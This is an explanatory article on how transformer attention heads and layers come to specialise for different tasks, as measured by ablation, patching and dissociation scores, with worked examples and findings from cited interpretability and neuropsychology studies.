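# Functional specialisation of attention heads and layers, and its link to generalisation

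## What are attention heads and layers, and what does it mean for a network to generalise?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and, in its most common form, predicts the next token. It is the standard design for large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Training improves the predictions by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each part computes. Any specialisation among the parts develops during training and is not assigned in advance.

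A part of a network is functionally specialised if it matters more for one task than for another. A network that has learned two tasks may use different heads or layers for each, or the same ones for both. Researchers test this by removing or altering parts and measuring the effect on each task. This matters in practice because developers want to train a language model to refuse some requests without worsening its answers to others, which may be easier if the two behaviours depend on different parts.

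### One sequence through two layers

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained small transformers on a copying task. Each input contains four solved examples and a question, and only the examples show which symbol to copy. One input is kqzbn:k, fhdsi:f, owrxc:o, vutpl:v, followed by jaegm: with the answer missing. All four examples copy the first symbol of the string, so the right answer is j. In other inputs the examples copy the last symbol, and the answer to the same question would be m.

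The network has two layers with four heads each. A lookup table maps each token to its embedding, a vector of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every later block adds its output. The input has 38 tokens, so there are 38 of these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers exchange information only by adding to it and reading from it.

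Layer one begins with its attention block. The four heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones (in this kind of transformer a head can look back but never ahead), and the block adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward block then takes the vector at each position, with no access to the neighbours, and computes

FFN(x) = g(x W₁) W₂

Multiplying by W₁ expands the 128 numbers to 512, and multiplying by W₂ brings them back to 128. Between the two multiplications, the block applies a nonlinear function, g. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a simple one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear function, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one, and the block could compute only weighted sums. The block's output also goes into the stream.

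The second layer repeats these steps with its own weights. The network then multiplies the vector at the final colon by one last matrix, which gives an output score for each of the 53 tokens in the vocabulary. The network has answered correctly if j has the highest score.

A second layer helps because its heads can use the first layer's output. For example, a head in layer one could attend back to the string from each label and record whether the label matches the first symbol or the last. A head in layer two could then collect those records at the final colon, and the network would pick j or m accordingly. Other arrangements would work equally well, and nothing in the design favours one that keeps the two rules separate.

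### What a single head computes

A head has to settle where to read from and what to copy. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain this through three roles that every position can play. The position that the head is currently filling in supplies a query. Each position that it might read from supplies a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which is the content it copies. Three learned matrices compute queries, keys and values from the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues combine them in one formula:

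Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing these dot products by √dₖ gives the scores, where dₖ is the number of entries in each query or key vector. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Multiplying by V then averages the values with those weights. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products, and with very large scores the softmax puts almost all the weight on one position and training stalls. Dividing by √dₖ counteracts this.

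With three tokens, j, m and the colon, we can compute one head's output at the colon using invented numbers. The query at the colon is (2, 0, 1, 0), so dₖ is 4 and its square root is 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| m | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| : | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

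The weights are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, each divided by their total of 11.11. The head's output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 0), or (0.67, 0.24). If the first number counts towards the answer j and the second towards m, this head favours j.

Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, while the values determine what it copies from those positions. Separate matrices produce the queries, keys and values, so an experimenter can alter the attention pattern without changing the values, or the reverse.

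### Why one head can be removed on its own

Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step of an attention block as stacking the heads' outputs into one long vector and multiplying it by an output matrix W. That sounds as if the heads get mixed together. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut W into blocks, one per head, and get the same result by addition:

[r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄] W = r₁W₁ + r₂W₂ + r₃W₃ + r₄W₄

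Here r₁ to r₄ are the outputs of the four heads. Each head adds one term to the stream, and removing the head leaves that term out. If the toy example has a second head whose output at the colon is (0.10, 0.60), the two heads together contribute (0.77, 0.84), and m scores slightly higher than j. Without the second head, the sum is (0.67, 0.24), and j scores higher. Ablation, which means removing a part to measure the harm, relies on this arithmetic.

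The output scores of the whole network can also be written as a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each feed-forward block (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The copying network has eleven terms: one embedding, eight heads and two feed-forward blocks.

Most real networks rescale the stream before a block reads it, a step called layer normalisation, and the scale depends on everything in the stream at that point. Removing a head also changes the input to parts in later layers. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that these later parts can compensate for the loss. A head may therefore look unimportant because something else has taken over its function.

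### Pretraining, fine-tuning and seeds

Training starts from random weights. The network makes predictions, a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, call the long first stage pretraining, in which a language model learns by predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained weights further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Bruijns and colleagues pretrained the copying networks, then fine-tuned them to give a special refusal token in place of the answer on one of the two tasks, with adjustments thirty times smaller than in pretraining.

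During in-context learning, the network infers what to do from examples in its input. Its weights don't change, so nothing it infers carries over to the next input. The copying task requires a modest form of this skill, because both rules appeared in pretraining and the network only has to identify which one applies.

The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, and a number called the seed fixes both. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained the same six-layer transformer 278 times, varying only the starting weights and the data order. The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but after identical fine-tuning on a new task, the best networks were about seven times as accurate as the worst on the hardest questions. Yang and Park then recombined the starting weights of ten runs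 with the data orders of the others, and found that neither alone determined how well a run did. A result from a single run may therefore be luck, so careful experiments repeat the training with many seeds.

### Memorising and generalising

A network generalises when it does well on inputs it did not see in training. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), there is little agreement on what good generalisation looks like, even though more than 1,200 papers in the main archive of language-processing research had mentioned it in their title or abstract within five years. In practice, the key factor is how the test data relate to the training data.

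Memorising is the easiest way for a network to reach a low training loss. Bruijns and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on a fixed set of 20,000 sequences and tested them on 500 new ones. With 50 symbols there are more than 312 million possible five-symbol strings, so memorised answers are almost useless on the test. In one condition, which mixed both copying tasks equally throughout training, the networks soon scored about 50% on the test, the score expected from copying the first or last symbol at random. The training loss kept falling, but only 22 of 100 seeds went on to reach 90% on new sequences. Bruijns and colleagues interpret the rest as having memorised the training set.

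A network that memorises can still use the context, though. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of random processes, in which the probability of each next symbol depends only on the current one. When the collection was small, the network used the context to identify which memorised process had produced the sequence, and it failed on new processes. When the collection was large, the network estimated the probabilities from the context, which also worked for new processes. At intermediate sizes, some networks generalised for a while and then went back to memorising as training continued.

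In-distribution generalisation means performing well on new examples of a task the network trained on, such as the 500 held-out copying sequences. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on a different kind of input, which for the copying network might be longer strings or a rule that copies the middle symbol. The boundary depends on what the experimenter holds back. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses three levels, holding out subtasks, whole tasks or whole categories of task. Its measure of similarity in the abilities involved falls from 0.74 to 0.51 to 0.29 across these levels.

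Good results on familiar kinds of input are weak evidence of good results on unfamiliar ones. Yang and Park trained networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving any coordinates. They then fine-tuned the networks to give the angle between two lines joining four cities, where all four lay in the Americas or all four lay elsewhere. On new questions of this kind, the median network scored 0.89. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and the networks that failed had often done as well as any on the familiar questions. Out-of-distribution accuracy can also depend on when in training it is measured. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), it swung up and down in some runs, while training loss and in-distribution accuracy were steady and consistent across seeds.

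### Two claims about specialisation

One claim is that networks with specialised parts generalise differently from networks that use the same parts for several tasks. In theory, either kind could generalise better, because separate parts keep tasks from interfering with each other, while a shared part may be forced to learn what the tasks have in common. In the copying experiments, the training schedule that produced more separation also produced more reliable generalisation to new sequences. This doesn't show whether the separation caused the improvement or the schedule caused both.

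The other claim is that a network should be able to learn a narrower refusal if its tasks depend on separate parts. If two tasks depend on the same heads, fine-tuning the network to refuse one may also make it refuse inputs from the other that it was meant to keep answering. Bruijns and colleagues found this pattern in two-layer networks that learned two ways of copying a symbol, but a large language model has to fit far more tasks into its heads and layers.

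## What does it mean for a head or a layer to specialise?

Neuropsychologists asked this question about the brain long before anyone asked it about transformers. They could not remove parts of it at will, so they studied people with brain injuries. If an injury impairs one ability and spares another, the two abilities show a single dissociation. If a different injury has the opposite effect, the two cases form a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking but not understanding, and damage to Wernicke's area does the reverse.

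### Single and double dissociation

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. According to Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, Teuber distinguished whether an ability depends on only one brain region (localisation) from whether that region serves only that ability (dedication).

Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Even if the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes may not be dedicated to vision. Teuber pointed out that the visual task may simply be easier to disturb. Similarly, a patient may be able to read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't imply that the brain has a separate system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read.

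A second patient with the opposite pattern makes this explanation much less likely. In the 1960s the dominant theory was that memories pass through short-term memory to reach long-term storage. The patient HM fitted this theory well. After surgery, HM could repeat six digits in order but could not form lasting memories of new events, as if only the last step had failed. But another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits and still learned new material at a normal rate. If everything had to pass through short-term memory, KF's long-term learning should have failed too. Psychologists turned to models with a second route into long-term memory.

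Differences in difficulty can still produce a false double dissociation, as the invented scores below show for a network with two heads, X and Y.

| Network | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Head X removed | 95% | 70% |
| Head Y removed | 20% | 45% |

Removing X harms task B more than task A, and removing Y harms task A more than task B, but removing Y is worse than removing X on both tasks. One shared mechanism could produce these scores if performance on task A held up under slight damage and collapsed under heavy damage, while performance on task B declined steadily. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, therefore asks for a cross-over, in which one removal does more harm on one task and the other removal does more harm on the other task. The table would show a cross-over if the network without Y scored, say, 90% on task B.

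Even a cross-over does not prove that two tasks use separate parts. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use the same two modules, but task A depends more on one and task B more on the other. Partial damage to each module would produce a double dissociation. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a network like this that David Plaut built in 1995. It learned to read 40 words by way of their meanings. Cutting connections near the letters mainly impaired abstract words, and cutting connections to a group of units that tidy up the meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Reading either kind of word used both parts, to different degrees.

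Chance can also produce misleading results, particularly in small networks. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units, the units between input and output. In the smaller network, a single contribution was often larger than the total signal reaching an output, so removing it could change the results in any direction. Such large contributions were rare in the larger network. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, likewise produced apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attributed them to the tails of a bell curve of performance.

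Bullinaria considers these effects artefacts because the networks are meant to model a brain with vastly more neurons. Someone who wants to understand the small network itself can treat them as real properties of that network, such as one head doing most of a task. But the same split may not appear with another seed or in a larger network.

### A definition relative to a set of tasks

A head, a layer or a group of heads is specialised for task A, relative to a set of tasks, if changing it harms A more than it harms the others. A double dissociation is stronger evidence that two tasks rely on separate parts of the model, because it requires one part where changes harm the first task more and another where changes harm the second more.

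Whether a head is specialised depends heavily on which tasks are compared, so it makes little sense to call a head specialised without naming them. A head that copies symbols from the string to the answer under both copying rules is not specialised for either rule. If the network had also learned to add numbers, the same head might be highly specialised for copying.

The harms to different tasks also need a common scale. In the copying experiments, a fall in accuracy from 100% to 50% leaves the network at chance between the two rules, but 50% would still be a good score on a task with fifty equally likely answers. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) quantifies the comparison with a dissociation score, which can be clearly positive for one task in a pair and not for the other.

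A layer and its heads can differ in how specialised they are. Suppose one head in a layer serves only the first-symbol rule and another serves only the last-symbol rule. Removing the layer would harm performance on both rules equally, so the layer is unspecialised even though both heads are fully specialised. A layer can also be specialised when its individual heads are not, if several of them do the same job and removing any one makes little difference.

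### Importance and attention patterns

A part that every task needs is important but not specialised. The neuroscientist Karl Lashley found that damage to one visual area of a rat's cortex abolished the habit of telling light from dark, while damage elsewhere in the cortex did not. But damage to more than about 15% of the cortex impaired a complex maze habit, wherever the damage was. Teuber concluded that any large injury may have a specific effect, which depends on its location, and a general one, which depends on its size.

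The same two effects appear in language models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads. Wang gave it 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict the repeat only by copying, so the fall in loss from the first block to the second measures how well it copies.

Wang then deleted two directions at a time from the 768-dimensional residual stream. Deleting two directions computed from the model's weights destroyed 92.3% of the copying gain, and deleting the two along which the stream varies most destroyed 87.4%. On ordinary text, the first deletion raised the loss by 1.6 and the second by 7.0. A rise of 7.0 means that the model gives the correct next token, on average, less than a thousandth of the probability it gave before, while a rise of 1.6 cuts that probability to about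 a fifth. The directions of greatest variation therefore matter for nearly everything the model does. Those computed from the weights are more specific to copying, but they must affect other predictions too.

Attention patterns are easy to read, so a head that always attends from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning might be called a disambiguation head. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) tested this inference from pattern to function with pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". It used two models from the Pythia family, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training.

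In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, one head put 76% of its attention from the ambiguous noun on the clarifying word. When Rivière and Trott inserted a filler between the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", so most of its apparent disambiguation was attention to the previous token. A neighbouring head still attended to the clarifying word despite the filler, but when the clues were verbs instead of adjectives, almost entirely different heads attended to them.

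The larger model, with 410 million parameters, had heads that kept attending to the clue wherever it stood and whatever its part of speech. Their attention patterns make them much better candidates for specialists, yet removing the learned attention of the six best made hardly any difference. Rivière and Trott scored each model by how well the distances between its internal vectors predicted human ratings of whether two uses of a word are related. The score is an R², with a maximum of 1. In the small model, disabling the candidate heads lowered it by about 0.03 more than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, the difference was about 0.001 on average, and it disappeared in the layer that scored best.

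So a head can have the right attention pattern even when the rest of the network can supply almost everything it contributes. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's heads overlap in function, which is plausible because it has 384 heads and the smaller model has 24. Their ablations used only the original sentences, so the heads might matter more on the varied ones.

### Few connections do not guarantee separate functions

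A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups. It is functionally modular if the groups do different jobs. One might expect structural modularity to lead to functional modularity, since groups that exchange little information can hardly work on the same task together.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this expectation in a setting that should favour it. They built recurrent networks, which update their state over several time steps, from two sub-networks (of 100 units each in the 2021 version of the work). Each sub-network receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must output the first digit if both are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise. For a 0 and a 3, for instance, the correct answer is 3.

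The task has an obvious modular solution, in which each sub-network recognises its own digit and sends the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. The task therefore remains solvable with almost no connections between the sub-networks. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of possible cross-connections that were present, trained the networks, and checked whether each sub-network had specialised in its own digit.

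They used three measures in the original experiment:

- Retrained readout. They froze the trained network and trained a new output stage to name one of the digits from the state of one sub-network. If the readout can name only the sub-network's own digit, the sub-network is specialised.
- Weight masks. They searched for the weights that the frozen network needs in order to name one digit, switching off the rest. Specialisation means that these weights lie mostly in that digit's sub-network.
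- Correlation. They held one digit fixed while changing the other, and compared the resulting states. If a sub-network's state stays similar only when its own digit stays fixed, it is specialised.

The retrained readout is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values. At first it had access to all 100 units and could not measure specialisation, because it could pick up faint traces of the other digit as well as the strong signal of the sub-network's own, and its accuracy was high for both. Béna and Goodman solved this by forcing the readout through a bottleneck of five units, so that it had to rely on the most prominent information in the sub-network's state and lost the faint traces.

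To compare the measures, they converted each into a score:

specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other)

Here "own" is the sub-network's result for its own digit, and "other" is its result for the digit that only the other sub-network sees. For example, accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, and equal accuracies give zero.

On the readout and correlation measures, the sub-networks specialised only when fewer than about 1% of the possible cross-connections existed. With 100 units in each sub-network, that means fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The weight-mask measure started to rise while more connections were in place. With more connections than the 1% threshold, each sub-network carried information about both digits, although the task never required it.

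The usual measure of structural modularity gives little warning of this. For two equal groups with every internal connection present, it is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

and runs from 0, when every cross-connection exists, to 0.5, when none does. At p = 0.11 the network already scores 0.40, which network scientists would call highly modular. At p = 0.01 it scores 0.49. Nearly all the change in function happens in the last small stretch of the scale.

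The journal version, published in 2025, changed much of the method. Béna and Goodman reduced the sub-networks to 25 units and replaced the weight masks with ablation. They trained a readout on both sub-networks together, then silenced one sub-network and measured how much worse the readout named each digit. They also redefined the score, which now subtracts chance accuracy from each result, rescales so that perfect performance is 1, and takes the plain difference. The earlier example of 0.9 and 0.3 accuracy would now score 0.67, so the scores in the two versions are not comparable. The main finding was the same. Specialisation was still weak at Q values above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum, this time on all three measures.

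In the new experiments, specialisation fell when the two digits tended to be the same, because identifying one then helps identify the other. It was stronger when the two sub-networks received different kinds of image. When both sub-networks received both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on their size. They specialised once each was too small to recognise both digits alone. Of the arrangements tested, this is the closest to a transformer, where all heads in a layer read from the same residual stream, but the comparison is loose because these were small recurrent networks classifying images.

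Specialisation could also change while a network was processing a single input. Each sub-network started out specialised in its own digit, but in networks with many cross-connections this specialisation collapsed as soon as the sub-networks began to communicate. Whether a part is specialised may therefore depend on the stage of processing, even for one network and one pair of tasks.

Other work supports the view that structure can encourage specialisation without ensuring it. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* starts from the observation that building modules into a network does not guarantee that they specialise. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) reports that heads differed more in how well they identified what a pronoun refers to in a transformer that tightly restricts how its heads communicate than in an ordinary one. This shows that some heads were much better than others at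 this one task, but not that the better heads were less useful for other tasks.

Training may organise the heads of an ordinary transformer into groups, even though the architecture does not. Wang used only the weights of GPT-2 small to measure how well the directions that each head writes to the residual stream match those that later heads read. The heads fell into five communities with strong links. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Replacing the output of all 30 with its average removed 94.7% of the copying gain, compared with 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Structure and function match in this community, but Wang picked it because its function was already known, so the experiment leaves open whether the other four have distinct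 functions. Each of the five spanned at least eight of the model's twelve layers, which suggests that a layer may often be the wrong unit in which to look for specialisation.

### One job on a narrow dataset, several on general text

Researchers usually discover what a head does by running the network on examples of one task, which can be misleading. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found this when they examined heads in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5, using a tool that shows a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text.

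Earlier research had identified one early head as a line-width head, which helps the model keep track of how long the current line of text is by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, the head also attends between the parts of years and long words. The model reads a year such as 1776 as two tokens, 1 and 776, and the head attends from the second to the first. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" back to "interpret". The head's internal vectors formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so these were unlikely to be a single function. Among years, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, so even "years" was too broad a description.

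Another head was known for picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. They included conversations and other ordinary text in which the model was about to repeat something from earlier. Luger and colleagues think the head's general function is to find and copy content that the model has marked as relevant, and that choosing an answer is a special case of this. They remain unsure, partly because they have no description precise enough to check against every example.

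Specialisation is different from responding to one kind of feature, as the two heads show. Interpretability researchers call a part monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The answer-selection head is probably monosemantic, but many tasks could depend on it, and it would not be specialised relative to those tasks. The line-width head is polysemantic, but it might still matter far more for formatting lines than for answering questions about history.

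Luger and colleagues did not set out to measure how much any task depends on these heads. They inferred each head's role from where it attends and what it copies, without removing it and measuring the harm. A claim of specialisation needs a measured difference in harm and a statement of the data used to measure it. For a large language model, a short list of tasks always leaves out most of what the model does. The copying networks avoid this difficulty because they learned only the two copying tasks.

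### Two heads that each do half of both tasks

Suppose that two heads each supply half of what the network needs for both copying rules. Removing either head harms both rules equally, so neither is specialised relative to the rules, even if the heads do completely different things. In the arrangement described earlier, a layer-one head checks whether each label matches the first or last symbol, and a layer-two head collects the results. These heads are specialised relative to the two steps, but not relative to the two rules.

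In some of Béna and Goodman's networks, each sub-network had its own output, and the more confident sub-network gave the answer. Training often produced one sub-network that recognised both digits and made the decisions, while the other supplied context. These networks had lower specialisation scores because the measures compare digits. Béna and Goodman accept that dividing the work into deciding and advising could count as another kind of specialisation.

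The split may also be uneven. If one head supplies 60% of what the first-symbol rule needs and 40% of what the last-symbol rule needs, and the other head does the reverse, the two heads show a double dissociation with a cross-over. By the definition they are specialised, though only slightly. They are also entangled, because changing either head to alter one rule will disturb the other rule. Anyone training a network to refuse one task and keep the other therefore needs to know how specialised the heads are, not just whether they are.

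### A specialised part with a backup

Neuroscientists have traditionally tested one region at a time, which *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* calls single-element perturbation analysis. This method works badly when another part can take over the tested region's function. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* notes that in such systems a deficit appears only after particular combinations of injuries.

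Wang's results on copying are an example from a language model. Removing the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the copying gain, while removing the whole community of 30 heads destroyed 94.7%. Removing any one of the other 25 heads had almost no effect, so an experimenter who only tested them individually would have concluded that they have nothing to do with copying.

The definition handles this case if it applies to groups as well as to single heads. The community as a whole matters greatly for copying, even though most of its heads seem not to matter individually. However, Wang's experiment is mainly evidence about Teuber's localisation question. Earlier research had found a circuit of about two dozen heads for another task, working out which person in a sentence receives something. The community contains two of that circuit's three name-mover heads, so it is probably not dedicated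 to copying.

The compute needed to test groups of heads grows quickly. GPT-2 small has about 481 million sets of five heads. The copying network has eight heads, which form 255 sets of any size, few enough to remove each set in turn.

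## How do ablation and patching show what a part of the network does?

To ablate a head, an experimenter replaces its output with another value while the rest of the network runs as usual, and the choice of value can change the result.

### Three replacement values

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly chosen input.

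*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on an input x into two pieces:

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average over the reference inputs and δ(x) is the deviation from it on this input. Zero ablation removes both μ and δ(x), mean ablation removes only δ(x), and resample ablation replaces δ(x) with the deviation from a different input. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream for every input, and later layers have adapted to that vector. Mean ablation then does no damage, but zero ablation may do great damage even though the head carries no information about the input.

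Replacing a head's output with zero may give the network a value that the head never produces. Kadem and Zheng warn that the network can then fail because it is in an artificial state rather than because the head was important. Using the head's mean output has a milder version of this problem, since a head that always outputs either +1 or −1 can average near zero, which it never outputs. Resampling uses only real outputs, but it puts misleading information into the network rather than only removing information.

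Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical, and asked for a verdict. Take a neuron, one of the numbers that a feed-forward block computes between its two multiplications, and suppose (these values are invented) that it is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Replacing it with a value v gives a dose of

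λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the pair, here 4, and Δ is the neuron's value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one. For the true statement, Δ is 3 − 5 = −2.

| Replacement on the true statement | v | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Resampled from the false partner | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Only the midpoint removes the difference between true and false. Zero ablation reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong as normal. On the false statement, however, zero ablation gives a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal for the correct answer, so an experimenter who averaged over both kinds of statement could easily misjudge the neuron. If the reference set is balanced, mean ablation gives a dose close to zero on average, but not for each pair. Dividing by Δ gives large doses to pairs with a small contrast.

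The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some experiments than in others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with 6.0% for five random heads. In the early experiments of *Thinking Sparks!*, however, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

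### Zeros in the wrong place, and scores that cannot fall

To remove a single head, the experimenter has to zero its output before the attention block multiplies the stacked outputs by the output matrix. After the multiplication, every number in the result mixes all the heads, so zeroing a slice removes part of each head's contribution. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, using a task where the model has to complete a repeated sequence of words. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.06, and no head ranked in the top five under both.

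The choice of score also affects whether a head looks specialised. The intact model got 99.5% of the copying questions right and none of the arithmetic questions that Huang used for comparison. Accuracy on arithmetic could not fall any further, so any head whose ablation reduced copying accuracy would have looked specialised for copying. Accuracy near 100% can also hide the effect of an ablation, because the model can give the correct answer a much lower probability and still choose it. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can always rise or fall.

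Huang removed one head at a time and averaged the effects of the top five. On new examples, removing one of these heads typically cut the probability of the correct word by about a third. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an average effect, nor did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers, so these heads matter for copying. To test whether they were specialised for it, Huang subtracted the harm to arithmetic from the harm to copying. About 8% of random sets scored as high on this difference as the top five, and 27% did in a larger repeat with 500 examples. This is weak evidence of specialisation, although the same test gave a clear positive result in a smaller model, DistilGPT2.

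### Scoring all the heads with one gradient

Removing every head in turn takes as many passes through the data as there are heads. In 2019 Paul Michel and colleagues published a shortcut. It multiplies each head's output by a mask variable ξ, which is 1 in the intact network and 0 when the head is gone. The importance of head h for a task is then

I_h = E |∂L / ∂ξ_h|

where L is the loss and E is the average over examples of the task. The derivative measures how fast the loss changes as one starts to turn the head down, and a single backward pass gives it for every head.

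This only approximates ablation, because it uses the slope at ξ = 1, and the slope may be quite different as ξ falls to 0. The absolute value stops opposite effects on different examples from cancelling out, but it also means that a head that makes the answers worse can score as high as one that makes them better.

Michel's group used the score to find the least important heads and showed that a model could do without many of them. In the same year, Elena Voita and colleagues trained a translation model to learn which heads to switch off by penalising the number left active. According to Kadem and Zheng, the model lost 79% of its 48 heads, while its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, stayed within 0.15 points. Both results were mainly about redundancy. Studying specialisation requires removing the most important heads and measuring which tasks the model does worse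 on.

### The dissociation score

*Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* ablated heads in BERT-base, a language model with 144 of them. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on two tasks at once. In AG, the model sorts news articles into four topics. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The researchers calculated how important every head was for each task, removed the 30% most important for one task, and tested the model on both. Then they did the same with the top 30% for the other task.

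| Heads removed | Accuracy on AG | Accuracy on QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.13% | 91.13% |
| Top 30% for AG | 85.94% | 65.04% |
| Top 30% for QNLI | 92.44% | 52.95% |

The dissociation score for a task A, relative to a task B, is

D_A = (accuracy on A without B's heads − accuracy on A without A's heads) / intact accuracy on A

For the two tasks this gives

D_AG = (92.44 − 85.94) / 94.13 = 6.9%

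D_QNLI = (65.04 − 52.95) / 91.13 = 13.3%

Both scores are positive, which the researchers count as a double dissociation. The mean is 10.1%, just above the 10% they require for distinct specialisation.

However, removing the "AG heads" lowers performance on AG by 8 percentage points and on QNLI by 26. These heads matter more for QNLI than for AG, so by the earlier definition they are not specialised for AG. The dissociation score doesn't detect this because it compares the effects of two removals on the same task, not the effects of one removal on both tasks. A positive score means that removing a task's own top heads lowers performance on that task more than removing the other task's top heads does.

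The dissociation score has the advantage of needing no common scale for the two tasks, but even on a common scale, removing the AG heads hurts QNLI more than AG. Guessing would score about 25% on AG and 50% on QNLI. Removing the AG heads eliminates 12% of the accuracy above guessing on AG and 63% on QNLI. The same correction would raise the dissociation scores to 9.4% and 29.4%, so whether a pair of tasks passes the 10% threshold depends partly on how one measures accuracy.

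QNLI may simply be easier to disrupt, since it requires the model to relate two pieces of text, while a few words are often enough to identify an article's topic. The researchers tested the effect of the input format with a new task, AG-Pair, in which the model decides whether two news articles have the same topic. Removing AG-Pair's top heads lowered accuracy by 38 points on AG-Pair and 26 on QNLI, while removing QNLI's top heads lowered it by 37 points on QNLI and 30 on AG-Pair. Removing each set of heads did more harm to its own task, so this is a double dissociation in the stricter sense as well. Yet the mean dissociation score is 10.6%, almost the same as before. The score alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so a study should also report the four accuracies used to calculate it.

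In a BERT-base model trained on five tasks together, including AG and QNLI, a control with random heads helps explain what the AG heads are.

| Heads removed (30%) | Fall on AG | Fall on QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Top for AG | 14.5 points | 20.9 points |
| Top for QNLI | 2.6 points | 32.8 points |

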